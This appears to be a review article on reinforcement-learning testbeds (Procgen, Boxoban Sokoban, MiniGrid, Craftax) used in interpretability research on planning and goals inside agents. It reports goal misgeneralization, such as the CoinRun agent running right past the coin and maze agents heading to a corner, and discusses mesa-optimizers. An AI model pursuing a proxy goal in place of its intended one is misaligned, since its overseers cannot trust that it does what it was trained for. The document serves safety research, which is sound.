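# Reinforcement-learning environments used after Procgen to study planning and goals inside agents

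## Procgen agents and what interpretability work learned from them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, through reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. The agent's *policy* is the function that maps what it observes to its next action. Today the policy is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights.

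Nobody specifies how a network should choose its actions when training sets its weights, so interpretability research tries to work this out from the trained network. The two questions that matter most for AI safety are whether an agent plans its actions in advance and which goal it pursues when conditions differ from those in training. Small game-playing agents are convenient to study because a researcher can observe every state of the game, move one object and run the game again. A *testbed* consists of an environment, the agents trained in it and the tools for studying them. Much of the early safety work of this kind used a testbed built on Procgen.

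### Generated levels and networks without memory

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 small video games. The older standard was a collection of Atari games, in which an agent meets nearly the same situations repeatedly, so a high score may reflect memorized moves. In Procgen, a program generates each layout, or *level*, at random. In Maze, it builds a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 squares, and a mouse has to find the one piece of cheese. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to a coin at the far right. In every game, the agent receives a 64×64 colour image and chooses one of 15 actions.

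Generated levels let researchers train an agent on one set and test it on another. Cobbe and colleagues did this with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted badly to the small sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

Cobbe and colleagues also built the games to need little or no memory, and this choice mattered more for interpretability. Several of the games have harder variants that do need memory, such as a maze in which the agent observes only a patch around itself. A *feedforward network* computes each action from the current observation alone. A *recurrent network* also carries a hidden state, a block of numbers that it updates at each step and reads at the next, so its action can depend on what came before. Cobbe and colleagues report that feedforward policies do about as well as recurrent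 ones. A feedforward network was therefore the natural default, and the safety researchers who took up Procgen kept to it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. At test time the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

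In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if it pursued a *proxy goal*. A proxy goal rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but different behaviour in some new situations. An example is a mouse that always found its cheese in the top-right corner during training and still runs skilfully to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that bumps into walls has lost its skill, which is a different failure.

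Langosco and colleagues plot how often this happened as curves rather than giving a single figure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give numbers from their own rerun. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only 3.63 points more than the 55.50% for a crude baseline that picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The baseline does this well because most coins lie more or less on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Several of them worked for a company that was presenting its own remedy, so they had some interest in the standard agent looking bad, but their result agrees with the original. Langosco and colleagues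 also found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible.

The misgeneralization is easy to fix once it is known. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to handle coins placed anywhere.

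*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument for why so little variety can matter so much. It uses a similar cheese maze as an example, written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for accelerators. Suppose the total reward in a level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which following the proxy can reduce reward. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it will accept the proxy-following policy. In the original CoinRun set-up, α was zero, so training gave no signal against "go right". The argument shows which policies training may accept, but which of them it finds depends on what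 the network learns most easily.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to identify the proxy the agent had learned. Their training method uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through in all 114 cases where it got there and kept moving right. The critic's estimates fit the goal "move to the wall" and the actor's behavior fits "move right", so the agent had learned two different proxies for the intended goal.

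Langosco and colleagues propose a criterion for saying that an agent acts "as if" it had a goal. They compare two probabilities for a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if the agent was pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidates. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if the agent was a "device", an unoptimized rule from observations to actions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward at test while p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. They tried this on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. A path to the old goal location counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while a path that wandered at random until it reached a familiar route got 0.0674. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so they judged CoinRun by watching the agent. Both methods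 consider only behaviour, so they would give the same result for a network that explicitly represented "the far right" and one that had merely acquired a strong habit of pressing the right key.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of networks that Langosco and colleagues had already trained. There were fifteen of these networks, all trained on Maze, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the one trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so the network's internal values, its *activations*, keep a map-like layout.

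The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour. Many mazes have a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split. The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor description of this agent. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: cheese to corner, decision square to cheese in steps, and decision square to cheese in a straight line. Removing the distance from cheese to corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

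The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, since a mouse that simply maximized reward would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues interpret it as a sign that nearness in the image triggers cheese-seeking. The effect may occur only in some networks. When they fitted the same model to thirteen of the fifteen networks, including the main one, the coefficients for the number of steps and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all thirteen, but the straight-line coefficient was zero in three and positive in one.

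The researchers next examined the activations about halfway through the network, where there are 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid, or 32,768 numbers for each image. They looked through the channels by eye and found eleven with high values wherever the cheese is. This correlation doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses those values. Finding out requires a *causal intervention*, which means editing the activations or weights and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted. In a maze, one writes a false cheese location into the network and checks whether the mouse heads there.

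Mini and colleagues first replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze and recorded whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels had carried only the cheese's location, the 11% should have been close to zero.

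A more detailed test in the appendix gives weaker support for the idea that these channels track the cheese. It averages the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. Swapping in activations from mazes with the same cheese location shifted the probabilities by 0.88%, against 1.26% for random locations, so roughly 70% of the change remained even when the cheese had not moved. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the shifts were 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a stronger result if the channels tracked only cheese, and suggest that the chosen channels may simply affect the output more in general. The average also includes many squares where the cheese's location makes little difference to the best move. Still, the evidence supports little more than the claim that these channels mainly carry the cheese's location.

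The best-known result is an edit to a single number. The researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen spot in the maze, and left the other 32,767 alone. The mouse often walked towards that spot and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works in general, they took the shortest path from the start to each target square, multiplied the probabilities that the policy gives to each correct move along it, and took the root that makes long and short paths comparable:

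P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Here πᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i, and t is the number of steps. Averaged over all squares of 13×13 mazes, P was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels.

These figures are per-step averages. If every correct move on a ten-step path had probability 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6% of the time, although a mouse that deviates can turn back and still arrive. The researchers had also removed the cheese for this measurement, so it did not compete with the edit, and they had tuned the edit's size. Steering worked well near the path from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner and got worse farther from it, although the edit raised the probabilities at every distance. Placing cheese on the target square worked better than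 any edit, so the network has other routes by which cheese affects behaviour, and the eleven channels are only part of the mechanism.

They also tried edits that need no knowledge of individual channels. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during later steps sharply reduced the probability of heading for the cheese at decision squares in 100 mazes, while adding it did nothing. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a longer post on the same work, reports that random numbers of similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector has a more specific effect. The cheese vector works in other mazes only if their cheese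 lies within about two squares of the original position.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations and speak of an internal "motivational API", but a channel that activates where the cheese is could instead represent what is in the image, with the pursuit of cheese encoded somewhere downstream. Editing the channel would redirect the mouse in either case. The behaviour of the cheese vector fits this perceptual interpretation fairly well, since subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it to an image that already shows cheese changes nothing. This interpretation is also incomplete, because subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behaviour in at least one maze. The study located something that carries information about where a goal object is, but did not establish why the mouse sometimes goes there and sometimes to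 the corner.

### A route recomputed at every step

The work also did not explain how the mouse navigates. The network can solve mazes that were not in its training data, but none of the edits changed whatever mechanism works out the route.

Even without memory, the maze network could compute a route in a single forward pass, the computation that turns one image into one action. The image contains the whole maze, and the network's fifteen layers perform fifteen successive steps of computation. One layer could mark the open squares next to the cheese, the next layer could mark the open squares next to those, and so on. When the marks reach the mouse, the direction they came from is the direction to go. The number of layers limits how far the marks can spread, though a filter that covers several squares at once carries them further. Nobody has shown that the maze network does this. It could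 instead rely on cruder regularities, such as following corridors that lead up and to the right.

The architecture does prevent the network from keeping the result. Its activations are discarded after each action, and it starts again from the next image. The mouse's path still looks coherent because the maze stays the same between steps, so each new computation tends to give a result consistent with the last. Showing the network the same image for longer makes no difference, since the same image always yields the same action probabilities. Mini and colleagues could therefore map the complete policy for a maze by placing the mouse on every square and drawing the preferred direction as an arrow. Such a map would be incomplete for a recurrent network, because its action on a given square could also depend on how the mouse got there.

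The drawback is that no plan lasts from one step to the next, so researchers cannot watch a plan grow longer or change. They can still follow the computation from layer to layer within a forward pass, but each layer may encode things differently.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a box-pushing puzzle, but its definitions of plans and search also suit mazes. A *plan* is a sequence of intended future actions represented inside the agent. For example, the activations might encode "right, right, up" before the mouse has moved. *Search* is generating several full or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. In a maze, the agent might generate two routes to the cheese, compare their lengths and take the shorter one. An agent that produces one route directly, without considering others, has a plan but does not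 search.

A plan must pass two tests to count as causally represented. First, a simple model must predict the agent's future actions from the network's current activations. Second, changing the activations must change the actions to match the model's new prediction. The simple model is usually a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. In a maze, a probe might predict which way the mouse will turn at a junction it has not yet reached. The second test is needed because a probe can succeed by reading information that the network doesn't use.

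By this standard the cheese channels are not a plan, because they mark a destination but contain no moves. The maze network may well contain a plan that nobody has looked for, since Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented one in another feedforward network, which they had trained on Sokoban for comparison. Search is harder to establish in any network, because researchers would have to find the chosen plan, the rejected alternatives and the comparison between them.

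The distinction matters for safety because much of the early worry about misgeneralized goals concerned *mesa-optimizers*, trained models that themselves pursue an objective by internal optimization. A maze network would be one if it generated possible routes, scored each by how close it ended to the top-right corner, and took the best, although training had rewarded only cheese. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without a mesa-optimizer and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. The behaviour they recorded in the CoinRun agent could come from an objective that it optimizes or from a well-trained tendency to go right.

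Deciding between these would require an agent whose intermediate reasoning persists long enough to examine. Recurrent networks offer this in principle. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that a recurrent network trained on Sokoban stores its future moves in its hidden state.

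## Why researchers changed environments and what they chose

That network came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley. Its researchers wanted a small network that plans, because a network must make plans before anyone can look for the goal behind them. In the post *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe the work as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals, and modifying those goals or the planning procedures that serve them. In the paper behind that post, Taufeeque and colleagues also give the practical reason that the network, with 1.29 million parameters, is complex enough to be interesting and small enough to analyse.

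### Stated reasons and inferred ones

FAR.AI took both the game and the network design from DeepMind. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues had asked whether an agent can learn to plan without having planning built in. Earlier planning agents either learned an explicit model of the environment and ran a search algorithm on it, or used a network structured like such an algorithm. Guez and colleagues instead used a fairly general recurrent network and *model-free training*, which gives the agent no explicit model of the environment to plan with. They needed tasks that reward planning, so they chose puzzles with far too many possible layouts to memorize. A wrong move can make some of these puzzles, including Sokoban, unsolvable, and the researchers expected extra thinking time to help most where mistakes are irreversible.

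The paper studied planning in general, not safety. It dates from 2019, the same year as Procgen, so researchers did not first turn to Sokoban because of Procgen's shortcomings.

FAR.AI's researchers come closest to criticizing Procgen work in their review of related studies, where they comment on what earlier researchers had looked for. They list the maze study by Mini and colleagues among investigations of planning in simpler settings, and observe that such studies often identify representations of the environment's state or of specific concepts instead of plans.

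Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), by contrast, built Craftax to be a fast and complex benchmark for reinforcement learning in general. They say that existing benchmarks are either too slow to use without enormous computing resources, like the video game NetHack, or not complex enough to challenge an algorithm, like MiniGrid and Procgen. They hope Craftax will help research on exploration, continual learning, generalization and long-term reasoning, and do not mention interpretability.

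A benchmark that every algorithm masters is useless for ranking algorithms, but it can still help researchers understand a network. A small network that has mastered its game is a good object of study, and FAR.AI's researchers valued theirs partly for being small.

Comparing the environments afterwards reveals other good reasons to use the newer ones now. Recurrent networks can keep a plan between steps. An agent that sees only part of its world may need to remember the rest, which gives researchers a memory to look for. A simple grid makes it easy to say what is true at each square and to check whether the network represents it. Neither FAR.AI nor the Craftax paper gave these as reasons for leaving Procgen.

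Researchers added testbeds to the ones they had, so "a move" is also a rather strong word for what happened. Few people were involved, and some worked with both the earlier and later environments. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-authored FAR.AI's Sokoban paper and a parallel study of the same architecture by Thomas Bush and colleagues. David Krueger co-authored that parallel study and the original CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues. Mazes also remained in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked with a JAX version of the cheese maze in 2025, and other groups studied transformers trained on mazes or networks that play chess. The Sokoban network attracted the most detailed work on planning.

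### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled area but cannot pull them. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall. If a box can no longer reach a target, the level is lost, although the player can keep walking until time runs out. The order of pushes also matters, because one box can block another. An agent that pushes the nearest box to the nearest target may lose the level long before the loss affects its rewards.

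Guez and colleagues released a large collection of generated levels called Boxoban. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play in. There are three sets of levels, in order of difficulty:

- The *unfiltered* levels come straight from the generator. Taufeeque and colleagues trained on 900,000 of them.
- For the *medium* levels, Guez and colleagues trained a small recurrent network but wiped its memory before every step. They then generated new levels and kept those that this network failed to solve in ten attempts.
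- For the *hard* levels, they trained a larger recurrent network, with its memory intact, on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels. They kept 3,332 further medium levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

Difficulty here means how hard a level was for particular networks. A network without memory failed the medium levels, so they are a natural place to look for what memory adds, though the network may have failed because it was small.

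Sokoban requires no memory, since the whole board is visible at every step. Yet after two billion steps of training, FAR.AI's recurrent network solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium levels, while a feedforward ResNet with more than twice as many parameters solved 97.9% and 59.4%. Memory seems to help mainly by letting the network spread its computation over several steps.

The agent receives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and receives 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 points at every step. An agent that solves a level in 30 steps, the median solution length for the unfiltered training levels, earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. At test time an episode ends after 120 steps.

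Besides the step penalty, training discounts future rewards by 3% per step, so the 10-point bonus counts for about 4.0 points when it is 30 steps away and about 3.3 when it is 36 steps away. An agent that wastes six steps therefore loses some of the bonus's value on top of the penalty, which is relevant to any claim that the network wastes steps on purpose. Guez and colleagues report a penalty of 0.01 per step, a tenth of FAR.AI's figure, so their agents would have lost less by idling.

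Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI also simplified the image by drawing each square as a single coloured pixel, instead of the 8×8-pixel picture that Guez and colleagues used. The network's internal maps then have the same 10×10 layout as the board, with one position per square. In the Procgen maze network, by contrast, one position in the layer that Mini and colleagues edited covered more than two squares of the largest mazes.

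### How DRC(3,3) computes a move

The network, DRC(3,3), is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM with three recurrent layers, and it runs them three times per environment step. Each pass through the layers is called a *tick*.

The layers are a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent design. An LSTM layer stores two sets of numbers: the cell state c, which serves as its memory, and the output h, which it passes on. It updates the cell state by

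c_new = f × c_old + i × g

where g is newly computed content, f sets how much of the old content to keep, and i sets how much of the new content to write. The layer then computes h from the new cell state. In a ConvLSTM, all of these are maps with the same layout as the board. The layer computes them with 3×3 filters, so the new value at a square depends on the inputs at that square and its eight neighbours. DRC(3,3) has 32 channels in each map.

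A single environment step goes as follows:

1. The encoder, which consists of two convolutional layers with 4×4 filters, turns the 10×10 image into 32 maps of the same size.
2. The first ConvLSTM layer combines the encoded image with its own previous output and the third layer's output from the previous tick, then updates its c and h. The second layer uses the first layer's new output in the same way, and the third layer uses the second's. All three layers also receive the encoded image directly.
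3. The network repeats this pass twice more, with the same weights and the same image.
4. The action head takes the third layer's output after the last tick, 3,200 numbers in all, and reduces it to 256. From these it computes a probability for each of the four moves. A separate output estimates the reward still to come.
5. The agent moves and the game returns a new image. The three layers start the next step with the c and h they already hold.

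If x_t is the encoded image at step t, s_t is the complete hidden state afterwards and F is one pass through the three layers, the recurrent part of this is

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

The hidden state contains 19,200 numbers, or 192 for every square of the board.

A 3×3 filter moves information only one square at a time. To speed this up, each layer computes the mean and maximum of each channel of its previous output over the whole board, combines them, and supplies the result to every square at the next pass. Guez and colleagues call this pool-and-inject. It lets distant parts of the board affect each square quickly, but the mean and maximum contain no information about where things are. The layers also receive a map of the board's edge. Guez and colleagues found that these additions help a little but are not crucial.

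The more important property is *serial depth*, the number of layers that information can pass through one after another. With D layers and N ticks, it is D × N per step, so DRC(3,3) has a serial depth of nine. Serial depth matters because some conclusions depend on earlier ones, and each needs at least some computation after the one before it. For example, a network may have to work out that a box must go left before it can go up, and that the player must first walk around to the box's right-hand side.

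A recurrent network can increase its depth by running for more steps. In a *thinking step*, the network sees the same observation again and its chosen action is not executed. DRC(3,3) has 9 layers per step, so six thinking steps add 54, and the network has gone through 63 layers by the time it makes its first real move. These thinking steps raise the share of levels it solves by a few percentage points. The ResNet has 27 convolutional layers in sequence and no memory, so its depth stays at 27, which DRC(3,3) passes on its fourth step. Layer counts are only a rough comparison, since a ConvLSTM layer does more than an ordinary convolution, and extra depth helps only if the network carries useful partial results forward.

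DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125 parameters, while DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick, has 987,525. Extra ticks add no parameters because every tick uses the same weights, so the difference implies 148,800 parameters for each additional ConvLSTM layer and 446,400 for all three, about 35% of the total. Another 64% connect the third layer's 3,200 outputs to the 256 units in the action head. If the planning takes place in the recurrent layers, an explanation of it has to account for fewer than half a million parameters.

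The map-like hidden state also helps the agent play. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM layers with ordinary LSTM layers, which have no spatial layout, the agent solved 74% of unfiltered test levels, down from 99%. Using exactly three layers and three ticks matters less. A version with nine layers and one tick learned more slowly on medium levels but ended slightly ahead, at 94% to 91.5%. Guez and colleagues favoured DRC(3,3) because it worked well in every domain they tried.

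Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copies of these networks and released them with their code and interpretability data. They found the original results hard to reproduce. Their learning curves match the published ones for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, but not for DRC(1,1), whose training was less stable. Some of the parameter counts in the original paper were also typographical errors, which its authors confirmed privately.

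### MiniGrid and its faster successors

Sokoban has fixed rules and a fully visible board, so it is poorly suited to studying memory for things out of sight and gives researchers little room to vary the agent's task. MiniGrid is more flexible. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a library first written for graduate students at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and designed mainly to be simple and easy to customize. It was already in wide use when the paper came out.

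A MiniGrid world consists of tiles that are either empty or hold an object, such as a wall, key, door, ball or box. In one task the agent has to go to an object of a given colour. In others it has to unlock a door or find its way through four rooms. Each observation includes the direction the agent is facing and a short text stating the mission, such as "go to the red ball". There are seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors, for example) and done. By default the agent receives a reward only when it accomplishes the mission.

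The agent usually sees only part of the grid, a condition called *partial observability*, so it may need memory. An agent that passes a key and turns away has to remember the key or search for it again. In an example in Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, the view covers 7×7 tiles, with three numbers for each. Researchers can also widen the view to the whole grid. This lets them train one agent that needs memory and another that doesn't on the same task, then compare the two networks.

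Changing a task in Minigrid takes little code, because one function lays out the grid, another computes the reward, and a user can replace either. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed 26 lines to generate the grid for a new go-to-object task. This makes tests for goal misgeneralization easy to build, but a user can also cause the problem by accident. The paper's sample code places the goal in the same corner of every level, and a similar regularity led the Procgen mouse to learn the wrong goal.

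Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, point out that some MiniGrid tasks change the goal between episodes, but none change the physical rules of the world. They wanted to train agents that adapt to unfamiliar rules. Most researchers could not repeat the best-known earlier work of this kind, because its environment was not public and a single training run took five weeks.

In XLand-MiniGrid, the rules and goals can change at each reset. In one example, the agent's goal is to get a red circle next to a green one, and putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns the two into a red circle. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the task unsolvable, because each object exists only once. In the experiments by Nikulin and colleagues, the rules and goals were hidden from the agent, which had to discover them by trying things and remember the results.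 The library comes with up to three million generated rule sets and copies of most MiniGrid tasks that do not depend on language.

This arrangement is useful for interpretability, although it was not designed for that. The environment stores every rule and goal as a short list of numbers, so researchers have an exact label for what the agent should have worked out by a given moment. They could then test whether the agent's hidden state represents a rule before the agent acts on it.

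XLand-MiniGrid is also very fast because it is written in JAX. Usually, the game runs on the computer's main processor and the network on a graphics processor (GPU), so data has to move between them at every step. JAX compiles both to run on the GPU and can advance thousands of copies of the game at once. Nikulin and colleagues report millions of steps per second during training, though this falls considerably on larger grids.

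*NAVIX* (2024) reimplements the original MiniGrid tasks in the same way. It reports a speed-up of more than 1,000 times and gives the example of week-long experiments that now take 15 minutes. That is a speed-up of about 670 times, so the larger figure presumably describes more favourable cases. Either speed-up would change which experiments a small group can run.

### Craftax

Craftax extends Crafter, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights, and has to eat, drink and sleep. Matthews and colleagues first rewrote Crafter in JAX as Craftax-Classic, with a world of 64×64 squares. They then built the full Craftax, which has nine floors with different terrain, 19 kinds of creature and 43 actions. The agent earns a reward the first time it reaches each of 65 achievements in an episode, from 1 point for basic ones to 8 for the hardest.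 It also gets a small reward when its health rises and a small penalty when it falls.

The agent sees only 7×9 squares at a time in Craftax-Classic, about 1.5% of the map, and 9×11 in Craftax. An agent that leaves a lake has to remember where it was or find water again. Researchers later used this demand in ForageWorld, a Craftax-style world for studying memory. Potions require a different kind of memory because the game reshuffles the effects of the six colours in every episode. The agent can learn what a red potion does only by drinking one, and that knowledge is useless in the next episode.

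The agent can receive either an image or a symbolic observation. In full Craftax, the symbolic version is a list of 8,268 numbers that encodes the block, item, creature and light level at each visible square, followed by the player's inventory and condition. Matthews and colleagues mostly used this version because it runs about ten times as fast as the image version. They first tried convolutional layers for the map part, but fully connected layers did better.

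That choice makes the resulting agents harder to analyse. Their recurrent agent stores its memory in a flat list of numbers with no map-like layout, so researchers can't tell from the architecture where it might hold the position of the lake and have to train probes to find out. The environment is easier to work with than the network because Craftax keeps its complete state in a single object that is easy to read and edit. Matthews and colleagues mention this as a convenience for algorithms that design training levels, but it is just as useful for causal tests.

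Craftax is also hard, which limits what researchers can learn about planning from its agents. After a billion training steps, the paper's baseline agents completed most of the basic achievements, and the recurrent agent got further into the intermediate ones than the others. None made progress on the two hardest groups, and training for ten billion steps barely improved the results. These agents have to explore and remember, but an agent that rarely gets beyond the first dungeon has had little chance to learn a plan that spans nine floors.

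Craftax's main selling point was speed. A billion interactions with Craftax-Classic took 51 minutes on a single GPU. Full Craftax takes about an hour for the same number, or roughly 280,000 interactions per second. On the project page for *The Craftax Benchmark*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues attribute most of the speed to running many copies of the game in parallel.

They also timed training, including the network's learning, for several environments on one machine. Full Craftax reached 266,961 steps per second and Procgen 7,638, so a billion steps would take about 62 minutes in Craftax and 36 hours in Procgen. This 35-fold difference is partly due to the training setups. The Procgen agent learned from images and used a different training program, while the Craftax agent used the faster symbolic observations. If images slow Craftax by the factor of ten that Matthews and colleagues mention,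 it would be only three or four times as fast as Procgen.

An environment's speed matters for questions about training, but it matters little for studying a single trained network, since running a small network a few thousand times takes little compute in any environment. Langosco and colleagues' fifteen maze networks, for example, let Mini and colleagues check whether an effect in their main network also appeared in the others. If an agent can be trained in an hour, a researcher can run the same check on dozens of networks, or train one network repeatedly from different random starting weights to see which internal features recur.

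### The four environments compared

The table describes Procgen as the safety studies used it, mainly through Maze and CoinRun, and the full symbolic version of Craftax. Matthews and colleagues measured the Procgen and Craftax speeds in the same test. The MiniGrid figures come from different measurements on other hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

| | Procgen | Sokoban | MiniGrid and its JAX successors | Craftax |
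|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observability** | Whole maze visible in Maze | Whole board visible | Usually a small area, such as 7×7 tiles; full view optional | 9×11 squares of a much larger world |
| **Need for memory** | Little, by design | Not strictly needed, but recurrent networks do better on harder levels | Depends on the task; greater when objects go out of view or rules are hidden | High: places, resources and potion effects |
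| **Irreversible mistakes** | None in Maze; death in CoinRun | Central: one bad push can lose the level | Depends on the task; XLand-MiniGrid adds deliberate dead ends | Death, and resources used up |
| **Labelling internal variables** | Moderate: positions are known, but activations do not line up neatly with maze squares | Easy: one position in the hidden state per square | Easy to label the world and, in XLand-MiniGrid, its rules; the rest depends on the network | Easy to label the world, harder to locate the same facts in a flat hidden state |
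| **Training speed** | 7,638 steps per second | No comparable figure; FAR.AI trained for 2 billion steps with a C++ version | Millions of steps per second in XLand-MiniGrid | 266,961 steps per second |
| **Available agents** | Fifteen Maze networks from Langosco and colleagues | DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and a ResNet from FAR.AI | Baseline training code for XLand-MiniGrid | Environment code; a baseline agent takes about an hour to train |

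## Behavioural tests of planning in Sokoban

The claim that DRC networks plan was first based on their behaviour. Many definitions of planning require an agent to consider possible futures using a model of its environment. Guez and colleagues pointed out that a network could learn to imitate such a planner almost perfectly and still might not count as planning under a definition based on mechanism. They instead took what they call a behaviourist approach and looked for three properties. A planning agent should generalize easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think.

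### Fewer levels and more boxes

After 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered test levels, while the ResNet that Guez and colleagues trained for comparison solved 14%. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% and the ResNet 96%. Three other networks with built-in planning components finished training solving between 56% and 84%, although the best of them had reached 90% in earlier experiments with a somewhat different set-up.

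The researchers then trained the networks on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. The larger network memorized less, although one might expect it to memorize more.

DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) trained only on levels with four boxes and were then tested on levels with up to seven, on a board of the same size. At seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate fell by 3.5 percentage points but stayed above 90%, while DRC(1,1)'s fell by 18.5 points. The solve rate of an older agent with built-in planning had fallen by 34 points.

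Planning could explain these results, but other explanations fit them about as well. A DRC network applies the same small filters at every square, so what it learns about a box in one corner carries over to other corners, and probably to a fifth box. DRC(1,1) is also a poor non-planning baseline, because it too solves more levels when given thinking time. The thinking-time test is more specific to planning.

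### What a few thinking steps change

Guez and colleagues gave trained networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. Across five networks and 5,000 medium levels, the solve rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, an LSTM without the map-like layout, did not improve. So a pause doesn't help every network with a memory, but the LSTM is an imperfect control because it was also a much weaker player.

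Sokoban suits behavioural tests of planning because some pushes cannot be undone, so a network that works out its plan a few steps late may already have made the level unsolvable. In a maze, an agent that takes a wrong corridor can turn back, so the same delay loses only a few steps. Computation before the first push in Sokoban therefore helps more than the same computation afterwards, and the difference can be measured by counting solved levels.

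Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same gain in their own copy of DRC(3,3). With six thinking steps it solved 4.7 percentage points more of the medium levels, and with sixteen the gain was slightly smaller. Guez and colleagues had tried at most ten steps and reported a gain of about 5%, and some later accounts wrongly attach the 4.7 figure to ten steps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in another DRC agent, which solved more medium and hard levels with up to five thinking steps than with none.

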